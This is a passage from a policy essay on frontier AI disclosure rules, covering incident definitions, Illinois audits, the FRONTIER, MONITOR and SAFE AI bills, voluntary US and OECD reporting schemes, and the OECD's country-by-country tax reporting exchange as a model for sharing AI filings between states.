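The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. California counts the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model without triggering a report under that clause. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops that condition and makes unauthorised access to the weights reportable within 72 hours. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an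 AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

A regulator doesn't have to do all the checking itself. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. If a framework requires outside testing before each release, the auditor can look for the contract, the test report and the date. This would catch a broken promise that California might learn about only from a whistleblower. But a company whose framework commits it to little would pass the audit by doing that little.

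The FRONTIER Act's July text contains a similar compliance audit. To keep the auditor independent, the bill bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. For the largest developers, the bill adds a second check by an "independent verification organisation", a private body with a federal licence. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which current state law does not require any auditor to do.

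To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would set out the tests and measures it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would follow up on problems. Its assessments would then run on a fixed timetable:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends an assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the findings first.
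2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer files the main findings and the verifier's opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

The bill also deals with the redaction problem in California's law. Developers would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of their own safety documents, and if a redaction in a verifier's assessment looked too broad, the Under Secretary could review it.

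If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

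The government would have less power over problems that call for more than a routine recommendation but fall short of an emergency. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its reports. It sets no specific penalty for refusing to make a recommended fix, although the Under Secretary could make some fixes compulsory by regulation. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

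Fathom favours private verifiers because, it argues, AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. Competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government can revoke the licence of any that does poor work. But the developer chooses and pays its verifier, so a verifier with a reputation for leniency could win more business, and a catastrophe that exposed its leniency might never happen, or might happen only once. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless an injured person can prove wilful misconduct. Few organisations might take the work without some protection, but this protection leaves the threat of losing a licence as nearly the only check on verifiers.

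The standard leaves much to judgement. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Two competent verifiers could differ tenfold on the probability that a model will help someone cause mass deaths, and there is little past data to settle the disagreement. A procedural audit, which checks whether the developer followed its procedures, is easier to do and will usually give a more reliable result.

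California is moving in the same direction. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November 2026 he released expert proposals that would go further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, developers would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

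### One test result in four files

An invented example shows how much depends on who receives a disclosure. In 2028, a large developer that sells in Europe and the United States gives an unreleased model to 30 people with no biology training and asks them to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Fourteen (47 percent) succeed, compared with six in a second group of 30 who have only a search engine. Under its safety framework, the company will delay release if half or more of the novices succeed with the model. It adds filters that block many biology questions and releases the model on schedule.

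The public model report has to summarise the assessment and its results. The company writes that the model gave novices some help but stayed below its threshold. The company redacts the details of the procedure for good reason, but a reader may then not learn how many people took part or how close the result was to the threshold.

The **customer documentation** may not mention the test. A firm building an assistant for university laboratories learns which uses the developer allows and how to connect the model to its software. It will probably learn about the filters only when they block a harmless question about cell cultures.

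The regulator's file is much fuller. The model report to the AI Office gives the method, the result and the reasons for releasing the model, and the office can ask for the individual scores. An official with some statistical training would notice that 30 people is a small sample. The true success rate could plausibly be from about 29 to 65 percent, so the company cannot be sure the model is below its threshold. The official could also check whether another developer ran a similar test on more people. The company does not have to file an incident report, because the result is a measurement and no one has been harmed.

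In Illinois, the auditor's file contains the unredacted framework and the records of the decision. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test before release, that 14 is fewer than 15, and that the right committee approved the decision, so the company passes.

A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also ask why the threshold is half when the search-engine group's success rate was only a fifth, and whether anyone tested that the filters work. The verifier might recommend repeating the test with 200 people. If the success rate stayed the same, the plausible range would narrow to about 40 to 54 percent, which still includes the threshold. Someone would then have to decide whether to release the model without a clear answer from the test. The main advantage of the fuller file is that someone outside the company could make that decision.

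### The bills before Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the checking and how much the government decides.

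The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties. According to Trahan's summary, this clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

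Trahan has since revised the proposal. The version she summarised on 19 November would displace only weaker state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she also planned to widen incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved) and open it to audit. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

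Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally, and models would have to meet government standards. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) outlined the bill on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. The Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time at the present pace of AI development.

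The draft that Anthropic has been circulating to lawmakers is not among these three bills. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. The clearest contrast is that the FRONTIER Act's July text would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a court to issue one.

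The White House has asked for outside checks without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

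## The case for keeping disclosure voluntary

The White House's end-of-year deadline for hiring auditors has no statutory basis, and the Trump administration and its industry allies mostly want to keep it that way. They object to laws that fix in advance what every developer must write down and when, though few of them object to companies testing their models or telling the government what they find. To deal with companies that behave badly, they would rely on existing law, which lets investigators demand documents after something has gone wrong.

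President Trump gave the political reason on 21 May 2026, when he declined to sign an earlier draft of his order on advanced models. He said the United States was ahead in AI and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). In the version he signed on 2 June, he attributed American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

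### The objections to a mandate

Tests of dangerous capabilities are still crude, and researchers keep replacing them. A law that prescribes a test may force companies to keep running it after everyone has stopped trusting the result. *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*, an opinion article on the OECD's website, argues that voluntary schemes adapt more easily. For example, the OECD opened its questionnaire for AI companies in February 2025 and by May 2026 had issued a revised version that took account of AI agents, without waiting for any legislature. This objection applies much more strongly to federal bills that would set safety standards than to SB 53, which lists topics and lets developers choose their own tests.

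Compulsory forms also tend to become routine. A company that must send California a summary every three months can resubmit the last one with a new date, and its lawyers will learn which phrases attract no questions. Engineers also describe a failed safeguard differently when their words might support a penalty than when they are writing to help other engineers learn from it.

Mandatory disclosure also takes up specialists' time. The staff best able to explain a biological-weapons test are the ones who run it, and they lose a week of testing for every week they spend reconciling the definitions in four laws. Bommasani and colleagues expected the burden to be small. They are probably right about the money, at least for a company with revenue above $500 million, but extra specialist time is harder to obtain.

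Filings would also be a target for theft. A regulator's archive could hold the weak points of every major developer's safeguards, so a spy would need to break into one office instead of six companies. Voluntary schemes also carry this risk. Under the federal testing agreements, developers often give the government models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Such a model would surely be more useful to a thief than a report. The risk of theft is a reason to secure the archive and keep it small, whether contributions are mandatory or voluntary.

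The last objection is that rules may slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on, and may also protect large American companies from small ones. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that corporations could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat". Both concerns apply more to a licensing system than to a disclosure law. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, whereas the voluntary federal scheme asks for access up to 30 days before a release.

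### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), the best-known academic attack on compulsory disclosure, is about mortgages, surgery and small print. It examines rules that require an expert party to give standard information to someone who has to make a decision, such as the rule that a lender must state the cost of a loan. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, both law professors, found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, then surveyed the research on whether such rules work.

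Some critics have concluded that mandated disclosure usually fails, and that the failure is inherent in the method. Lawmakers have to choose the right information and define it clearly. The company has to interpret the rule, collect the data and present it fairly, often against its own interest. The reader then has to notice the document, understand it and act on it. Failure at any step can make the disclosure useless, and the reader's steps fail most often. Many readers can't do the arithmetic in a loan agreement, and even those who can are given more disclosures than anyone could read. Education doesn't solve the problem, since only about 15 percent of people who left retirement seminars planning to change their investments did so.

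Other scholars think this goes too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* presents one scholar's reply that the pair ignore many situations where mandates seem to work. Bubb, in *TMI?*, a review of their later book, argues that the best design for disclosure is still undecided.

Much of the critique is weaker when the reader is an expert regulator. An official at the AI Office reads files from a small number of developers, is paid to understand them and can write back with questions. The critique also only partly covers filing with a regulator, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider define their subject as pre-packaged information meant to help the recipient choose wisely. But regulators could be overloaded too. An office with six staff and a steady flow of quarterly summaries, incident reports and audits might read them no more carefully than a borrower reads a loan agreement. Public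 safety frameworks fall between consumer disclosure and regulatory filing, since few customers will read them but journalists and researchers can do so on customers' behalf.

Three of their points don't depend on the reader at all:

- **Fixed costs.** Collecting data and training staff costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. One modest research programme spent 17 percent of its budget dealing with its ethics board, whose main job was to supervise what researchers told their subjects. The state AI laws reduce this problem by sparing smaller developers the heaviest duties.
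- **False completion.** Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule may think they have solved the problem and drop more effective measures. This hasn't happened with frontier AI so far, since Illinois and California have both gone on to legislate on audits.
- **Legal cover.** A court may uphold a harsh contract term because the seller disclosed it correctly. An AI developer that had filed every form might similarly argue, after an accident, that it had behaved responsibly.

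The critique is also awkward for supporters of voluntary reporting to rely on. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider tell policymakers to work out which problems need meaningful regulation and what kind would help, rather than recommending that companies be left alone. And a compulsory report that fails because nobody can use it would also fail if it were voluntary.

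### Early access for the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

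The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that companies have given government testers more than any state law requires, and some of that testing has led them to strengthen their safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues described. But an outsider can't judge how well the approach works in general, because a count of evaluations doesn't show what the testers found or whether a developer ever delayed a model as a result.

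The June order added a second scheme, which works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

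The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Under its text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which is earlier than the public release that press accounts often describe as the end point. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's usefulness for making biological weapons would not count towards the designation.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's managing director, Sean Cooksey, called the change a minor win for the technology industry, which still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

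Officials showed the resulting framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. They had still not made it public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, and that officials have not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

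The secrecy has annoyed people who agree on little else. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, made a similar complaint and called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Thierer's complaint weakens the case for voluntary disclosure more, because a small company can at least look up what a statute requires of it.

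The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee all three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and the audit reports go to the company's own board.

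On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to hold their first compliance reviews by then.

### The Hiroshima reports

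The oldest international disclosure scheme is based on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of large democracies began work on at a 2023 summit in Hiroshima. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire with 39 questions on matters such as testing, security, incident handling and the labelling of AI-generated content. Organisations that choose to answer do so once a year, and the OECD publishes all their answers.

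*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings study, examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and the rest from six other countries. The organisations included OpenAI and Anthropic, but also telecoms operators, consultancies and three firms with fewer than ten employees.

The organisations' answers were hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most did not separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, partly because many questions asked only whether the organisation did something. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the developers under the closest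 public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policy documents instead. Those web pages can change, so readers may later be unable to tell what the company had reported.

The OECD's own study of the first 20 reports, published in September 2025, was more favourable. Many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems and reduce risks, according to a press release that EACCNY reposted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. This finding is based on companies' own accounts. The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it does not verify the substance of the answers, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

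The clearest benefit may be internal. Bogen and colleagues found that answering the questions can help an organisation spot gaps and settle who is responsible for what. They summarise work by University of Tokyo researchers, who interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to ranking the reports. Those objections are understandable, but customers can't reward the safest company unless they can compare companies' safety.

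Participation grew from 25 reports in 2025 to 35 by 30 November 2026, according to the OECD's list, with nine countries represented in each year. Ten of the new reports came from France, which had none the year before and hosted the launch of the revised questionnaire. The growth came mostly from organisations far from frontier AI development, including the Paris transport operator RATP.

The same list shows that organisations may pledge to report and then not do so promptly. More than 50 had pledged to complete the new version when the OECD (2026) launched it in May, but about 20 of them had done so six months later. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that had not, although they can still file at any time. At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again, and all nine had passed the 12-month limit. The only penalty is that the OECD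 may remove them from its web page.

### Who can stay out, and what can change

The obvious reply to all these schemes is that the company whose information matters most can decline to give it. Participation varies a good deal from one scheme to another:

| Scheme | Participants | Who receives the information | Some who are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Government testers | Meta, as of May 2026 |
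| Framework under the June order | Developers that choose to submit a closed model | Government officials | Developers of open-weight models, apparently |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | The company's own board | Microsoft, Amazon |
| Hiroshima reports | 35 organisations in 2026 | Anyone | Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers |

Anthropic and OpenAI have joined the testing agreements and the accord, and they also file Hiroshima reports. Meta has joined only the accord, under which companies send nothing to outsiders. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the signing but did not sign. Chinese developers may not be eligible for the Hiroshima scheme, which is open only to organisations in certain jurisdictions. Bogen and colleagues count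 13 countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the process but whose companies may not be able to report.

Supporters of voluntary governance often point to the internet, whose technical standards spread without compulsion. The OECD article makes this comparison. But companies had a strong reason to adopt those standards, because they couldn't connect to other networks without them, whereas an AI developer can skip a safety questionnaire and still sell its model.

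Terms can also change without any public process. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect new directives from the Commerce Secretary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre has no permanent legal standing. One director's tenure ended after four days, when White House officials reportedly became concerned about his ties to Anthropic. If officials rewrote the secret August framework, outsiders would have no earlier text to compare it with.

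The administration can answer that companies have strong reasons to cooperate. In June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had improved their security, and the FTC is now investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The threat of such action may well work better than a $1 million fine. But the threat also makes the schemes less voluntary than they look, and regulators who start investigating after an incident obtain the documents too late to prevent it.

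Not every AI developer opposes a mandate. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with compulsory testing by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The article suggests that self-interest played a part, since such a system would favour large, well-funded companies. This is the moat Ferguson described, and it is a good reason to look closely at who a mandate covers.

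### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

The accord's deadlines will be an early test of voluntary commitments. If all six companies hire credible auditors on time and fix what the auditors find, such commitments will look much stronger than the Hiroshima pledges suggest. If companies miss the deadlines and face no consequences, critics will be able to cite the accord as an example of voluntary commitments failing.

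Meta and xAI offer a more direct comparison. Neither files a Hiroshima report, so if the documents they publish under SB 53 contain kinds of facts they had never volunteered, that would show that compulsion produces information. Careful generalities would instead support the claim that mandated forms become a formality. Records of how many hours safety staff spend on filings would also help, because the argument that disclosure diverts their effort depends almost entirely on that number.

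The case against compulsory filing would be much stronger if someone stole documents from a regulator's archive, and much weaker if officials first noticed a danger in a compulsory report. Supporters of voluntary testing have more trouble producing evidence because their best cases are confidential. CAISI could help them by publishing delayed reports, without sensitive details, on how often its testers found a serious problem and what the developer did next.

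## The case for exchange between states, and how tax authorities do it

From 2027, a developer that releases a frontier model worldwide may have to file separately with the AI Office, authorities in three US states and South Korea's science ministry. Most other governments will receive nothing, even if millions of their citizens use the model. Supporters of exchange between states would address both problems by having the developer file once with its home regulator, which would pass the filing to other governments with a stake in the model.

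Filing once would save time for the specialists who run safety tests, which answers one of the better objections to mandatory disclosure. A developer would also find it harder to give different accounts to different governments if they all read the same file. Governments with no frontier developer of their own would gain most. They can pass a disclosure law, but a company with no office, staff or assets in the country has little reason to obey it, whereas its home regulator can compel an answer.

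The drawbacks of exchange are that more people hold the file and every recipient depends on the home regulator to collect it properly. Tax authorities accepted a similar trade-off in 2015 and have exchanged reports on multinational groups since 2018. Their system, though not designed for AI, is a working example of the "file once" rule.

### Proposals for AI

In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues make the proposal closest to a filing exchange. They don't think a single global AI law is viable, so they want governments to keep their own rules but share a data format. Each government would have an AI office with a register of systems. An international technical foundation would maintain the format and oversee identifiers, so that each product had the same number in every register. A hiring program could then appear in two registers under one number,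 with different test results in each because the two laws require different tests. Offices could pass the key facts to each other so that the company wouldn't have to enter them again.

Buckley and colleagues borrow this from finance, where companies already have global identifiers and file accounts in a format that allows for national variations. Their plan would set the format of filings, but it would not give an office the legal authority to send a confidential filing abroad. Many of their examples concern products such as hiring software and self-driving cars, for which comparable measurements are easier to define than for an AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

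*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and others, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify states instead of companies. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals. Governments would then have less need to read each other's filings, because a state's certificate would be evidence that its regulator could be trusted to read them.

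Scholefield and colleagues then propose their own "conditional AI safety treaty". AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. For models above that threshold, government testers would examine each model during development, auditors would check the developer's security and governance, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would need to include both the United States and China to be effective.

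The same review identifies a practical limit on exchange. An institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, because these tests require deep access and security clearance. Foreign institutes would then have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence or repeating the tests.

Reluctant states also need a reason to join. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring states without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced AI chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor national rules. The import ban is a much stronger incentive than access to other governments' filings, but it works only while the countries that make the chips agree to withhold them.

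None of these plans copies the tax system, which is more modest in that no tax authority can use it to halt anything. But the tax exchange has been running for eight years, while the AI treaties have not yet been put into practice.

### The three tax documents

The tax rules deal with avoidance through the prices that companies in the same group charge each other, which the group itself sets. Suppose a factory in a high-tax country pays €50 million a year to a sister company in a low-tax territory for the use of a brand name. If an independent company would have paid €10 million, the group has moved €40 million of profit beyond the reach of the factory's tax authority. The authority can examine the factory's accounts, but it can't easily find out whether the sister company employs anyone.

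In 2015 the OECD and the G20 countries agreed on a remedy, known as Action 13 from its place in a 15-point plan against tax avoidance. Shroff's *Representation for Australia Public CbCR* (2024), a bank executive's submission to the Australian Treasury, includes the OECD's final report on the subject. Under Action 13, large groups prepare three documents:

| Document | Contents | Who receives it |
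|---|---|---|
| Master file | Overview of the whole group: ownership, main businesses, patents and other intangible assets, internal financing, tax position | Each relevant tax authority, directly |
| Local file | One local company's significant dealings with the rest of the group, and the reasons for the prices | The tax authority of that country, directly |
| Country-by-country report | For each country: revenue, profit, tax paid and accrued, capital, accumulated earnings, employees and tangible assets. Also a list of the group's companies and what they do | The ultimate parent's tax authority, which sends it to the others |

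Under this system, governments exchange only the country-by-country report, which is little more than a large table. An official at the factory's tax authority might see that the group made €400 million in the low-tax territory with 12 employees, and €3 million in the factory's country with 900 employees. The figures don't prove that any price was wrong, but they give the official a good idea of where to look.

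Only groups with revenue of at least €750 million in the previous year must file the report. In its *Guidance on the Implementation of Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting* (2015), the OECD expected this threshold to exempt 85 to 90 percent of multinational groups, while the remaining groups would control about 90 percent of corporate revenue.

Adopting a single template meant that some governments had to give up information they wanted. The OECD's final report records that several countries, mainly emerging economies such as Brazil, China and India, asked for figures on interest, royalties and service fees paid within each group, saying they found it hard to get information about groups based elsewhere. The template left those figures out, and the participating states agreed to require groups to report exactly what it contains.

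That discipline is hard to maintain. Australia later drafted a law requiring large groups to publish similar information using figures from their audited group accounts, whereas the OECD lets groups use local companies' accounts. Shroff, a head of tax at the bank Nomura, objected that preparing the numbers from two sources would take a great deal of time and staff.

### How a report reaches another government

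The routine is much the same every year:

1. Within 12 months of the end of the financial year, the ultimate parent files the report with the tax authority of the country where it is resident.
2. That authority checks which other countries appear in the report as home to one of the group's companies or taxable branches.
3. Within 15 months of the end of the year, it sends the report to the tax authorities of those countries, provided an exchange agreement is in effect. For the first year of reporting it has 18 months.

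Exchange is automatic, so the recipients don't have to ask for the report or explain why they want it.

A tax authority needs two legal instruments to send taxpayers' information abroad. The first is a treaty that gives it the power to do so, which can be the multilateral Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, a bilateral tax treaty or a narrower agreement on tax information. The second is a "competent authority agreement" with the receiving authority, which settles what they will send, when and in what format. Under the multilateral version of this agreement, each authority lists the partners it accepts, and exchange begins only when both have listed each other, according to the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes*. A government can therefore join the system and still refuse to exchange information with a particular state.

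Greece's 2026 list of exchange partners, in Mondaq's *April 2026 Monthly Tax Briefing* (2026), shows how wide one country's network can be. Greece has two-way exchange with 58 jurisdictions. It receives reports from another 19, including Bermuda, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but sends them none. The 58 exclude other EU members and the United States, which are covered by separate legal instruments, but include China and Russia. It is striking that a NATO country's tax authority keeps a formal exchange relationship with Russia in 2026, though a place on the list doesn't prove that a report has ever arrived.

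Under the model agreement in the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015), a tax authority that receives a report may use it only to assess the risk of tax avoidance and, where appropriate, for economic statistics. It may not calculate a company's tax from the report. If a local office does so, its government must concede the adjustment when the two states discuss the case. But if a report looks suspicious, the authority may ask further questions in an audit and change the company's tax bill based on the answers.

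Under the agreement, a recipient that suspects an error tells the parent's tax authority, which must use its own legal powers to deal with the error. If a recipient seriously breaks the rules on confidentiality or use, the sender can consult it and then suspend exchange with immediate effect. A state that leaves the agreement must keep protecting the reports it has already received.

### When a state can demand the report directly

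Exchange sometimes fails, and the OECD model law then allows a state to require the group's local company to hand over the report. This is local filing, which has nothing to do with the "local file" described above. A state can insist on it in three situations:

- The ultimate parent has no duty to file a report in its own country.
- The two states have a treaty, but no exchange agreement is in effect by the filing deadline.
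- An exchange agreement is in effect, but the parent's country has suspended exchange without a valid reason or persistently failed to send reports. The state that wants the report must first notify the local company of this failure.

In any of these situations, a group can avoid local filing by appointing another of its companies as a "surrogate parent", which files the report in a country that has a working exchange agreement with the state concerned.

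These rules omit one case. Suppose the parent has to file at home, but its country has no treaty at all with the state that wants the report. That state can't rely on the absence of a filing duty, because the duty exists. It can't rely on a missing exchange agreement, because the model law counts that only where a treaty is in force. Nor can it complain of a persistent failure to exchange, since the law defines this as the failure of an agreement that is already in effect. The possible outcomes are as follows:

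| Must the parent file at home? | Treaty between the two states? | Exchange agreement? | Does the second state get the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | None in use | Yes, by local filing |
| Yes | Yes | In effect and working | Yes, by exchange |
| Yes | Yes | In effect but persistently failing | Yes, by local filing |
| Yes | Yes | None | Yes, by local filing |
| Yes | No | None | No |

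The model law's definition of a treaty widens the gap slightly. It covers only treaties that authorise automatic exchange, so an older treaty that provides for exchange only on request seems not to count.

A state without a treaty can demand the report while the parent's country has no filing law, but loses that right when the parent's country passes one. Every new filing law is progress for the system as a whole, but it can perversely leave such a state with less information than before.

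A model law is not binding, so a government could write a broader one. But governments assess each other's rules in the OECD's peer reviews, and the terms of reference for these reviews, quoted by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, contain the same restriction. States face no penalty for never requiring local filing, but a state that demands a report from a local subsidiary without a treaty could receive a bad review and, the group fears, end up on a blacklist.

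One argument for making states sign a treaty first is that it binds the recipient to another government, which can stop exchanging reports if the recipient leaks one. A company that files locally has to rely on the recipient's own courts. But the model law already allows that weaker protection whenever it permits local filing. It requires the recipient to protect the report to the standard of the multilateral Convention, and it could have required the same of a state without a treaty.

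The restriction may also be meant to encourage states to sign treaties, but a state can't sign one without a willing partner. Tax Research UK's *OECD fails to deliver country-by-country reporting as required by the G8* (2015) objected when the rules were new that many developing countries still lacked the necessary agreements. Joining the multilateral Convention would make exchange possible with many partners at once. It would probably not be enough to obtain reports on American groups, because the United States exchanges them under bilateral agreements. The OECD counts just over 41 of these.

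An excluded state can still require the master file and the local file under its own law, and it can audit the local company. In the earlier example, the factory's tax authority would have the group's explanation of the €50 million fee, but not the best reason to doubt it, which is the table showing 12 employees and €400 million of profit at the other end.

The Tax Justice Network would let any state demand the report locally if exchange fails to deliver it for any reason. It would prefer groups to publish the reports, which it says contain nothing sensitive. The argument for local demands might also apply to an AI developer's account of its safeguards, but the argument for publication would not.

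### How well the tax system works

The OECD has tracked the spread of the system in annual reviews. The ninth, which also covered 142 jurisdictions, was out by late October 2026, when the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) covered its findings on Azerbaijan. The eighth, from September 2025, gives a useful picture of the whole network, and IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (2025) sets its figures beside those of the year before:

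| Jurisdictions with | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| A filing law | 115 | Over 120 |
| At least one exchange agreement | 93 | 101 |
| A confidentiality assessment that required no action plan | 99 | 107 |
| Sufficient measures to ensure appropriate use | 84 | 89 |

Tax authorities began exchanging country-by-country reports in 2018. By 2025 there were more than 4,900 exchange relationships, and filing laws covered almost all groups above the €750 million threshold, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025).

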